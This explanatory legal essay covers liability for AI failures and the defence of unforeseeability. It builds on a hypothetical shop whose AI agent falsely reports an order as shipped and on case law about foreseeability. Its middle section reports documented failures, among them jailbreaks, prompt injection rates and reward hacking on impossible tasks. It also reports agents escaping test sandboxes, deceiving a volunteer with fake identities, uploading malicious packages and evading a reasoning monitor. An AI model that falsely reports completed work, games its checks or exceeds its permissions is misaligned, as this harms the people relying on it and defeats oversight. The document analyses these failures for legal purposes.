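# Liability for known failures of AI systems and the defence that the harm was unforeseeable

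## What does a deployer claim when it says a failure was unforeseeable?

Liability for AI failures is the area of law that decides who pays compensation or faces punishment when an AI system causes harm. Most of its rules predate AI. Courts in the United States and England start from the ordinary law on carelessness, defective products and crime, and many of those rules depend on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised the risk before the harm occurred. Foreseeability is awkward to apply to AI systems because researchers and AI companies have published long accounts of how the systems fail, but nobody can predict which request will produce the next failure.

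The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the system. The deployer is the person or company that puts it to use or offers it to others, and the user is whoever gives it instructions or material to work on. A company that runs its own model as a public chatbot is both developer and deployer. In England, at least, a claimant has to sue a person or a company, because the system itself cannot be a defendant. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding July 2026 statement by a panel of lawyers and academics, deals with harms that nobody caused deliberately. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce concluded that an AI is not a legal person, so nobody can be liable for its wrongs in the way an employer is liable for an employee's.

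### The ventilator part

A shop that sells medical supplies processes its orders with an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks through other software with little supervision. In its system card, a report on how it tested the model and what failures it found, the outside company that developed the agent warns of two problems. The agent sometimes marks tasks complete without doing them, and hostile text in a message can steer it, which is called prompt injection. Both are known failure modes, meaning types of failure that somebody has documented publicly or reported to the deployer.

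The agent marks an order for a ventilator part as shipped, but the part never leaves the warehouse, and a patient who needed it is injured. The patient sues the shop, and the shop answers that the failure was unforeseeable.

Here the shop is the deployer and the customers who place orders are users. If a clinic ordered the part, the patient is neither, because the patient never used the system. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) cites a real example of such a shop, a 2025 trial in which Anthropic and Andon Labs let an AI system run a small automated shop for a month.

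### What the patient has to prove

The patient's most obvious claim is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. American state courts, as Abungu sets out, divide it into five elements:

- Duty: the law required the defendant to take reasonable care towards the claimant.
- Breach: the defendant did something a reasonably careful person would not have done, or left undone something such a person would have done.
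- Factual cause: the harm would not have happened without the breach.
- Proximate cause: the harm is close enough to the risks the defendant created for the law to make the defendant pay for it. English lawyers discuss this under the name of remoteness.
- Damage: the claimant suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

English law has much the same requirements, which Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* lists as a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm.

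The shop would owe a duty of care even if it did not use AI. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) bases a deployer's duty on its relationship with the victim, so a doctor owes patients the care of a competent doctor with or without the software. The law also imposes a general duty of care on anyone whose conduct puts others at risk of physical harm. Because the patient suffered a bodily injury, a negligence claim is much stronger than it would be if the missing part had only cost a clinic a day's income. American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely economic loss and leave such disputes to contract law.

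Foreseeability is relevant to duty, breach and proximate cause, but not to factual cause. Whether the patient would have been safe if the parcel had arrived depends on facts about the ventilator and the delivery, not on what anyone expected.

### Liability without fault, and criminal fault

Negligence is a form of fault, which strict liability does not require. According to the comparative account in Erdélyi and Erdélyi's *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2020), strict liability usually attaches to a source of danger rather than to the conduct that created it. The main example is liability for defective products. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that the English statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, probably does not cover an AI system that is purely software, whereas Herbosch expects American courts to treat AI agents as products. Foreseeability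 still matters under strict liability. Erdélyi and Erdélyi argue that the law imposes strict liability on people who can control a danger, and that nobody can control a danger they cannot recognise.

Criminal law grades fault by what was in the accused's mind. From the most serious to the least, the rungs are:

- Intention: the accused acts in order to bring about the prohibited result.
- Knowledge: the accused does not desire the result but foresees it as virtually certain.
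- Recklessness: the accused is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway.
- Negligence: the accused should have been aware of such a risk but was not.

For the lowest rung, criminal law usually demands gross negligence, a failure of care far worse than the kind that supports a civil claim.

### Seven arguments behind one word

A defendant who calls a harm unforeseeable could mean any of several things, and the meaning determines who has to prove it. In the table, the defendant is sometimes the shop and sometimes the developer of the agent.

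| Argument | What the defendant would say about the ventilator part | Who carries the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | The law does not make shops guard against this kind of event | The claimant, before a judge; California starts from a general duty |
| Reasonable care | The risk was too slight to call for more precautions | The claimant |
| Harm too remote | Late parcels were a foreseeable result, but a medical injury was not | The claimant |
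| Intervening act | A stranger's hostile message caused this | The defendant, in California |
| Unexpected use | Nobody expected a shop to use the agent for life-critical orders | In California the claimant first shows a foreseeable use, then the defendant proves misuse |
| Undiscoverable defect | No available science could have found the flaw | The producer |
| No guilty state of mind | The managers were unaware of the risk | The prosecution |

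The standard of proof depends on the kind of case. Under the California wording given in Maison Law's *Jury Instructions*, a party to a civil case has to show that its account is "more likely true than not true", while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

The argument about duty is the most ambitious of the seven because it would excuse a whole class of defendants. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a model instruction for the state's civil juries, collects the leading cases, which start from a general duty of care and allow an exception only where public policy clearly supports it. The judge considers the category of careless conduct and leaves the particular facts to the jury. A shop making this argument would need to persuade the judge that businesses that let software fill medical orders unsupervised owe no duty of care to the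 people waiting for the goods. It could not base the argument on foreseeability in states whose courts have removed foreseeability from the question of duty. Abungu names Arizona and Wisconsin among these, though most states still consider foreseeability when deciding duty.

American judges have long disagreed about whether foreseeability belongs under duty or proximate cause. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard caused a passenger's package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring Helen Palsgraf, who was some distance away. Judge Cardozo held for the majority that the railway owed her no duty, because the guard could not have foreseen harm to her. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large and that a jury should consider foreseeability as part of proximate cause. The choice matters because a judge who finds no duty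 ends the case before a jury can weigh the facts.

The dispute over breach is more modest. The jury asks how a reasonably careful person would have acted, in the words of the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), and weighs how likely an injury was, how severe it might be and what precautions were available. The shop can concede that it knew of the risk and still say that its precautions matched it. The jury judges the danger as it stood before the harm occurred. Abungu borrows an illustration from the tort scholar Jonathan Cardi: two friends drink the same amount and drive home, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers.

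The outcome matters again at the remoteness stage. A Connecticut court asked whether the injury "was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". According to Abungu, a claim can fail at this stage if the type of injury was unforeseeable, the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events, or the victim was outside the group the conduct endangered. The shop might argue that the foreseeable results of a false "shipped" entry are complaints and refunds. That argument would be easier to make about a box of gloves than about a ventilator part.

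An intervening act is a later act by someone else that may relieve the first wrongdoer of responsibility. The shop can plead it only if hostile text steered the agent, because no third party is involved if the agent simply skipped the task. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) requires the defendant to prove all four of the following about the third party's misconduct: that it came after the defendant's own conduct, that a reasonable person would find it highly unusual or extraordinary, that the defendant neither knew of it nor had reason to expect it, and that it led to a different kind of harm from the one the defendant's conduct could reasonably have been expected to cause. For deliberate or criminal acts, which would include many prompt injections, the Council's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025) sets a separate test, and the burden of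 proof is again on the defendant.

A related defence in product law is that the product was used in an unexpected way. OpenAI pleaded "unforeseeable use" when it was sued by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. In California, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, the claimant first has to produce evidence that the injury happened during an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The defendant then has to prove misuse that was, in the words reproduced in CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*, "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable". A defendant who proves this avoids strict liability altogether. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *UJI 13-1403 NMRA* (2025), by contrast, does not treat mishandling as a defence for the defendant to prove, so that the jury concentrates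 on whether the risk was foreseeable rather than on how badly the user behaved.

The argument that a defect could not have been discovered is a defence for producers, known as the development-risk defence. It depends on the state of scientific and technical knowledge, not on what one company knew.

"Unforeseeable" changes meaning again in a criminal case. A civil court mostly asks what a reasonable person would have foreseen, while a criminal court asks what the accused actually foresaw if the offence requires more than negligence. A defendant's arguments can therefore conflict. To show reasonable care, the shop might produce emails in which its managers discussed the system card and chose their precautions. A prosecutor could use the same emails as evidence of recklessness, since they show that the managers knew of the risk.

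### A type of failure and a particular instance

A deployer that says a failure was unforeseeable may mean that nobody knew this kind of failure happens, or that nobody knew it would happen in this particular case at this particular time. Much of the confusion about unforeseeable AI failures comes from treating these two claims as one.

Suppose the agent falsely marks one order in a thousand as complete and the shop takes 200 orders a day. In twenty working days, the shop handles 4,000 orders and should expect about four false completions. If the failures occur independently, the chance of a month with none is 0.999 to the power of 4,000, or about 2 per cent. The shop can therefore be nearly certain that the failure will occur without knowing which order it will affect. It is telling the truth when it says it could not have predicted the loss of the ventilator part in particular, but the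 system card had already described this type of failure.

Lawyers on each side have reason to describe the failure in the way that helps their case. Abungu expects claimants to frame the risk in general terms and defendants to dwell on the particular chain of events. A description can be as broad as "software makes mistakes", which everyone foresees, or as narrow as "the agent will fail to send this part to this patient on Tuesday", which nobody could foresee. "The agent reports work it has not done" lies in between. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce favours describing the kind of act. In the passage that Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes, it says a developer or deployer is very likely to be liable for what an AI does autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", a phrase that does not specify how broad a kind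 may be.

Scholars disagree about whether AI failures fall into recognisable kinds. Herbosch thinks that those of current systems do, because people can expect an AI tool to produce errors and can tell from its task roughly what harm an error would do. Erdélyi and Erdélyi believe that some systems fail in ways too complex to anticipate. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and so mistook huskies in snow for wolves. This is an odd example for their purpose, because the experimenters had deliberately chosen training pictures with snow behind every wolf and no husky. Whether a failure is surprising depends a good deal on what the observer already knows, and this one would have surprised someone who had never seen the training pictures but not the experimenters who chose them.

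A deployer can avoid liability even for a failure that everyone foresaw. The shop might have had a worker check every "shipped" entry against the courier's receipts and still not noticed that one parcel was missing, because the courier's record was wrong. A court could then find that the failure was foreseeable but that the shop had taken reasonable care, and the patient's negligence claim would fail.

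## Which failures of AI systems are documented, and how often do they occur?

The shop in the ventilator example had a system card that described the failure in advance. Real deployers often have more warning, because developers, academics and government testers have published accounts of the same few kinds of failure for years. Five are likely to come up in litigation: jailbreaks, prompt injection, fabricated facts, reward hacking, and agents that exceed their permissions. A court would want to know when each became public and how often it still happens with the available safeguards in place (the residual failure rate). The dates are better documented than the rates, because testers count different things and often test with the safeguards off.

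### Jailbreaks

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what these safeguards are meant to prevent. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two reasons why jailbreaks work. First, models are trained both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a request can be written so that these two aims conflict. Second, safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the rest of training, so a model may not refuse a harmful request that is written in an unusual form.

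Users were posting jailbreaks within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The best recent measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body whose staff pose as attackers and time how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which UK AISI published in December 2025, says they found one in every system they had tested. The expert needed 10 minutes to find one for one model, using a weakness that was already public. The expert needed more than seven hours for another model, released six months later, and had to develop a new attack.

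Both of those tests concerned biological misuse, against which developers have unusually strong defences. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 15 times easier to break.

These figures measure effort, so a deployer cannot use them to work out what share of its customers will attempt a jailbreak or how many will succeed. It can learn that the choice of model matters, and that a more capable model is not necessarily better defended. In data from a public attack competition, UK AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the differences in robustness. The institute attributes the rest mostly to how much work developers put into their defences.

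Developers do not claim they can rule out jailbreaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes breaking the company's cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible. Stricter filters also block more legitimate requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the company chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked on its classifiers' false alarms. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic was recording about 55 per cent fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and that the company said the safeguards were as robust as before.

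### Prompt injection

Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that the attacker is usually an outsider rather than the user, who may be the victim. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which words are commands. Fortune (2025) gives the example of web page text, invisible to a human reader, that gets an agent to share the user's emails or drain a bank account.

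The Decoder, a technology news site, dates the problem to at least GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The programmer Riley Goodside posted examples in September 2022, and the software developer Simon Willison named it prompt injection the same month. Greshake and colleagues (2023) then showed that the hostile text could be in a web page or message that the system retrieved, as with the shop whose agent reads customers' messages.

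The largest public measurement comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with UK AISI. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 simulated deployments, and that more than 60,000 of them, about 3.3 per cent, succeeded. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 3.3 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.967¹⁰⁰, or about 97 per cent. Real attempts are not independent and the agents differed, but in the study nearly all the agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

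Safeguards considerably reduce how often prompt injections succeed. When Anthropic tested a browser agent against 123 attempted injections in August 2025, 23.6 per cent succeeded without its new safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. In November 2025, it reported a success rate of about 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 on a different browser test, and said that no browser agent was immune. In the Opus 5.5 system card of September 2026, Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products.

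OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses automated attacks to find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent. In the post, which Fortune quotes, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder objected that people can learn to recognise a scam, whereas only the developer can repair a technical flaw.

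### Fabricated facts and citations

A language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, so it can generate a plausible citation to a case or journal article that does not exist. Researchers call this hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that some errors are statistically expected for facts that follow no pattern and appear rarely in the training text, such as an obscure person's birthday. The usual tests make the problem worse by awarding a point for a lucky guess and nothing for admitting ignorance.

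In 2020, Maynez and colleagues documented invented content in the output of systems that summarise news articles. Since 2023, American courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing invented citations.

Alongside the 2025 paper, OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models had to answer without searching the web. The older model, o4-mini, answered 75 per cent of the questions wrongly and 24 per cent correctly, and declined 1 per cent. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 26 per cent wrongly and 22 per cent correctly, and declined 52 per cent. Of the questions each model answered, the newer one got 54 per cent wrong and the older one 76 per cent. Ordinary users would meet much lower error rates, because the people who built the test picked questions that an earlier model had got wrong.

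OpenAI concluded that no model will ever be perfectly accurate, because some questions cannot be answered, but that models can avoid fabrication by declining to answer. However, a model that declines half the questions may not be much use to a business. OpenAI is less optimistic about prompt injection.

More recent models also make things up while carrying out tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's testing of its April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, lists fabricated input data and citations of sources the model had not consulted. Deployers sometimes contribute to falsehoods through the system prompt, the standing instructions they write for a model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to comply when a system prompt asked it to assert something false.

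### Reward hacking and false reports of success

In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, a program scores each attempt at a task, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. If a coding task counts as done when certain checks pass, code that passes the checks and does nothing else scores as well as a real solution. Satisfying the measure without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. One form of it, a false report of completion, hurt the patient in the ventilator example. If a "shipped" entry in the order log counts as success, it is easier to make the entry than to arrange the delivery.

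This is the oldest of the five problems in the AI literature. Amodei, Olah and colleagues described it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). In the same year OpenAI reported that a system it had trained on a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the course, but outscored human players by about 20 per cent on average.

Anthropic measures reward hacking by setting tasks that are impossible to complete as intended, so an apparent success is a sign of hacking. It runs the tests with and without an instruction not to hack. The figures below come from *Reward Hacking* and cover Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026), and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

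| Type of impossible task | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, with instruction | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 45.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 24.0% | 31.6% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The instruction reduced hacking in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the instruction than without it. That may be noise, but a deployer that relies on a line in the system prompt has reason to check whether the line has any effect.

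The table does not show that the model cheats on a third of ordinary work, since most ordinary tasks are possible. However, in a later account of several security incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

### Agents that exceed their permissions

Deployers limit an agent through instructions and through technical controls such as passwords, network restrictions and sandboxes (closed environments meant to separate the agent from other systems). An agent that meets an obstacle may look for another route to its goal and, if the controls leave one open, may take it without authorisation. OpenAI published a mild example in September 2024. During a security exercise on a broken test system, its o1 model got the answer through a misconfigured part of the system that it was not supposed to use.

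In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. It found a fourth incident in August. Anthropic said all four happened during security exercises in which the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

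UK AISI had its own incident in the same month. Its staff ran security exercises 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent), as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3 per cent). In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public project, but the volunteer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm.

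Newer models do better. In November 2026 Anthropic reported tests of how often models in a deliberately weakened sandbox used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec.

Anthropic and UK AISI describe the novelty of the July behaviour differently. Anthropic says that its incidents were more severe than anything it had reported before but "do not represent categorically new failure modes". UK AISI calls the behaviour it saw "possible, sustained, and new", and admits that it did not anticipate the severity. A claimant would quote Anthropic to argue that the harm was foreseeable, and a defendant would quote UK AISI to argue that it was not. The two statements are compatible because they describe different incidents. Developers already knew that agents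 sometimes go beyond their instructions, but UK AISI had never before seen one try to deceive real people in this way.

Technical controls would have prevented much of this. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and found that its new live monitors reliably block the behaviour. It does not expect any single safeguard to be enough. Another monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning described the real internet as a simulation.

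### From a test rate to a deployer's own rate

| Type of failure | When it became public | Recent measurement | Can a deployer reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 2022 | UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system tested by late 2025 | Yes, by choosing a well-defended model and filtering requests |
| Prompt injection | 2022 | About 1% of attacks on a browser agent with safeguards (November 2025) | Yes, by limiting what the agent reads and what it can do without approval |
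| Fabricated facts and citations | By 2020 | Wrong answers to 26% of hard questions, without web search (2025) | Yes, by checking facts and sources before relying on them |
| Reward hacking | 2016 | 37.5% of impossible coding tasks, or 20.0% with an instruction against it (April 2026) | Partly, by checking results independently of the agent's own report |
| Exceeding permissions | 2024 | 3.1% of scenarios in a weakened sandbox (November 2026) | Yes, by restricting credentials and network access |

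A deployer cannot simply apply a figure from this table to its own business. Mythos 5 exceeded its permissions in 21 per cent of UK AISI's runs and in 39 per cent of Anthropic's weakened-sandbox scenarios. In Anthropic's simulation of the software library incident, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. These figures can all be correct because each describes the model's behaviour in a different set of circumstances.

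Many of those circumstances are harsher than ordinary use, since testers remove safeguards and set impossible tasks to provoke failures. By comparison, Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found that in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, the model took certain unwanted actions to complete a user's task. That could still mean nearly 100 such completions in every million.

Tests can also understate the danger. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the Mythos 5 incident because it had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and offered no legitimate solution. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models. Pogorelec reports that, according to Anthropic, this makes the model's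 behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

What a deployer needs is the rate for its own mix of work. Suppose a share *p* of the shop's orders are impossible to fill, the agent falsely reports success on a fraction *a* of those, and it does so on a fraction *b* of the rest. The overall rate is

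*r = p × a + (1 − p) × b*

If one order in 200 is for something out of stock (*p* = 0.005), *a* is 20 per cent and *b* is 0.01 per cent, then *r* is about 0.0011, or 11 false reports in every 10,000 orders. Nearly all of them come from the out-of-stock orders. If supplies run short and *p* doubles, the overall rate nearly doubles too, even though the model has not changed. A system card might include a rough estimate of *a*, but only the shop can measure *p*.

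The shop can also measure *r* directly by comparing entries with courier receipts. If it checks a random sample of 3,000 "shipped" entries and finds no false ones, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. That result applies only to the model, instructions and kind of orders the shop had when it took the sample.

The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent between two models released five months apart is good evidence that the developer had made progress. It is also evidence that the developer knew about the failure, since it had to measure the failure to report a decline. Anthropic still gives prompt injection, reward hacking and sandbox escapes their own sections in the Mythos 5.2 system card, as the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows. A defendant might argue that the fall made the failure too rare to expect. A lower rate may affect how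 much more care a deployer needed to take, but the type of failure was still known.

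## How specifically must a harm be foreseen?

A defendant can be liable even if nobody foresaw the exact accident. American and English courts usually require only that a reasonable person would have foreseen harm of the same kind, so lawyers argue about what counts as the same kind. The ventilator patient's injury was foreseeable if the risk is described as false reports by AI agents in general, but not if it is described as a false report about this particular order.

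Lawyers call this the level-of-generality problem, and it is much older than AI. *Foreseeability Conventions* (Witt and Savige, 2023) describes a 1952 version by the tort scholar Clarence Morris. Morris thought that no jury would call the most ordinary accidents unforeseeable or the most freakish ones foreseeable. For the large group in between, the result depended on how the court described the facts. A detailed description made the accident unforeseeable and a general one made it foreseeable, and Morris found "no authoritative guide to the proper way to describe facts". The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that the problem arises because any event has a great many true descriptions, not because the word "foreseeable" is ambiguous or vague. A better definition would therefore not tell a court which description to use.

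### Where American courts ask the question

In an American negligence case, the question of how specifically the harm must have been foreseeable can arise at the duty, breach and proximate cause stages. A narrow description of the harm is most dangerous to the claimant at the duty stage, because the judge can end the case before a jury hears it.

States differ a good deal over duty. Cardi (2011), in *The Hidden Legacy of Palsgraf*, surveyed the case law of every US jurisdiction. According to Abungu, who reports the results, nearly all the courts considered foreseeability when deciding duty, and they often called it the most important factor. They disagreed about what had to be foreseeable. In nearly equal shares, they looked for a foreseeable harm, a foreseeable harm to this claimant, a foreseeable risk, or just foreseeability in general. They also worked at different levels of detail:

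- Most examined the particular claimant's injury or risk.
- Others asked whether the conduct created a class of risk that included the injury, although in practice this often led them back to the particular facts.
- A handful asked only whether the conduct created some general range of harm, and left the claimant's own injury to the proximate cause stage.

Abungu gives the example of a hospital whose AI agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient then dies. A judge who focuses on the particular injury might accept the developer's argument that nobody could have anticipated this scheduling error, and dismiss the claim without a trial. Abungu wants judges to consider the general category of harm instead, asking only whether an agent of this sort can injure patients by malfunctioning. Under that approach, the claim would proceed.

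The American Law Institute went further and removed foreseeability from the question of duty. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law, called Restatements, often persuade courts but do not bind them. Under section 7 of the Third Restatement of Torts (the volume on physical and emotional harm, 2010), anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. A judge may make an exception for a whole class of cases on grounds of principle or policy, but not because one accident seems unforeseeable. The Institute wanted juries to decide foreseeability because it depends on the facts of each case.

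Section 29 limits a careless defendant's liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. According to a comment on the section, which Witt and Savige quote, those risks need only include "the general sort of harm suffered by the plaintiff".

According to Abungu, Kentucky (2013) and New Mexico (2014) have joined Arizona and Wisconsin in no longer considering foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty. Kentucky's courts made this change mainly because trial judges had been dismissing too many claims before trial. Writers classify New York differently. Abungu lists it among the states that examine each case closely for foreseeability, whereas Witt and Savige say it has sharply reduced the part foreseeability plays in duty.

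### Six accidents

Witt and Savige use *Palsgraf* to show how two judges can describe the same event differently. It was probably not foreseeable that helping a passenger onto a moving train with a newspaper-wrapped package, which turned out to contain fireworks, would cause an explosion and injure a woman many feet away, but it was almost certainly foreseeable that careless railway staff might injure someone on the platform. Cardozo chose the first description and Andrews the second. Cardozo was also concerned with who the victim was, and wrote that a claimant sues "for a wrong personal to her" (quoted in FindLaw's *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Case Summary*). That requirement does not help the shop much, since a person on a ventilator is an obvious victim of mistakes by a business that sells ventilator parts.

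The leading English authority on the kind of harm that must be foreseen is the Privy Council's decision in *The Wagon Mound* (1961). A ship's engineers carelessly let furnace oil overflow into Sydney harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf, where it fouled the slipways and later caught fire, causing extensive damage. Anyone could have foreseen the fouling, but the trial judge found that the defendant did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. The Privy Council, then a final court of appeal for Australia, held that the foreseeable fouling did not make the defendant liable for the fire, because the damage had to be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". This replaced an older English rule that a careless person was liable for every direct consequence.

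The owners of two ships burned in the same fire brought a second case, *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*. They won in 1966 because their evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small risk of fire. Courts can therefore reach different conclusions about whether the same harm was foreseeable, depending on the evidence.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh took a tea break and left an open manhole under a canvas shelter with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys took one of the lamps inside to explore. It fell down the hole, the paraffin vapour exploded, and the younger boy, aged eight, suffered severe burns. Nobody would have expected a dropped lamp to cause an explosion, but the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, still held the Post Office responsible because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. It was no defence that a known source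 of danger had caused them in an unexpected way.

In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), by contrast, the claimant lost. A factory worker accidentally knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of molten liquid at about 800°C. After a minute or two, the heat changed the cover chemically and released water, which turned to steam and made the liquid erupt over Doughty, who was standing nearby. At the time, nobody at the factory knew that heat could do this to the material. The Court of Appeal was prepared to accept that a splash from the falling cover was foreseeable, but it would not treat the eruption as a larger splash.

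The judges in *Jolley v Sutton* (2000) disagreed about how to describe the danger of a rotten boat that a London council had left near a block of flats for about two years. Two teenage boys propped the boat up with a car jack to repair it, and it fell on one of them and left him paralysed. The Court of Appeal thought the foreseeable accident was a child falling through the rotten planks, which was a different sort of accident from the one that happened. The House of Lords reversed that decision because children could be expected to meddle with an abandoned boat and hurt themselves somehow. Lord Hoffmann said that the general kind of injury must be foreseeable, not its particulars. He added that the council admitted it should have removed the boat to prevent minor injuries, and that doing so would have prevented the serious one at no extra cost.

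The best-known American example is *United Novelty v Daniels* (Mississippi, 1949). *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) recounts how a company had a young man clean its coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat ran out of a machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The company was liable even though nobody could have foreseen a burning rat, because an explosion was the kind of harm one would expect from using gasoline near a flame.

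In both countries, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact way it happens usually need not be. It also does not matter if the injury was much worse than anyone would have expected, as long as it was of a foreseeable kind.

*Doughty* is the hardest of the six to fit into this rule. Hughes and Doughty were both burned by something that everyone knew could burn people, and a court could easily have described the eruption as hot liquid escaping from a vat. The difference seems to be that everyone understood the basic danger of a paraffin lamp, while the reaction in the vat was unknown. Lord Hoffmann's point about cost is also hard to reconcile with *Doughty*, since keeping the cover out of the vat would have prevented both the splash and the eruption. But the House of Lords did not overrule *Doughty* in *Jolley*, so defendants can still rely on it to argue that they are not liable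 for harm caused through a mechanism nobody knew of, even if the victim's injury looks ordinary.

### Three versions of the ventilator case

In the original version, a familiar failure causes a familiar harm. The shop could cite *The Wagon Mound* and argue that an injury is a different kind of harm from a refund, as fire was from fouled slipways. But a shop that sells parts for breathing machines knows that a patient who goes without one can be injured.

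The shop might get more help from an American flood case that Witt and Savige discuss. In January 1959, ice and high water on the Buffalo River tore a badly moored cargo ship loose. It struck a second ship, both jammed against a drawbridge that nobody had opened, and the river backed up and flooded property for three miles. Judge Friendly held the ship's owner responsible for the flooding, reasoning that a drifting ship foreseeably damages riverside property. He would not have allowed a claim by a patient whose doctor could not get across the blocked bridge. The ventilator patient was also hurt because something failed to arrive. But the shop had accepted an order for the part that patient was waiting for, whereas the shipowner had no connection with the doctor or his patient.

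If the clinic that ordered the part sued the shop for lost income under its contract, it would face a stricter rule. In the leading case, *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier delivered a mill's crankshaft late and the mill stood idle. The owners could not recover their lost profits because they had not told the carrier about their special circumstances. Witt and Savige argue that courts use the word "foreseeable" in both areas of law but describe the loss in much more detail in contract cases, where the parties could have discussed the risk in advance. A court could therefore find that the patient's injury was foreseeable but the clinic's lost income was not, even though the same missing parcel caused both.

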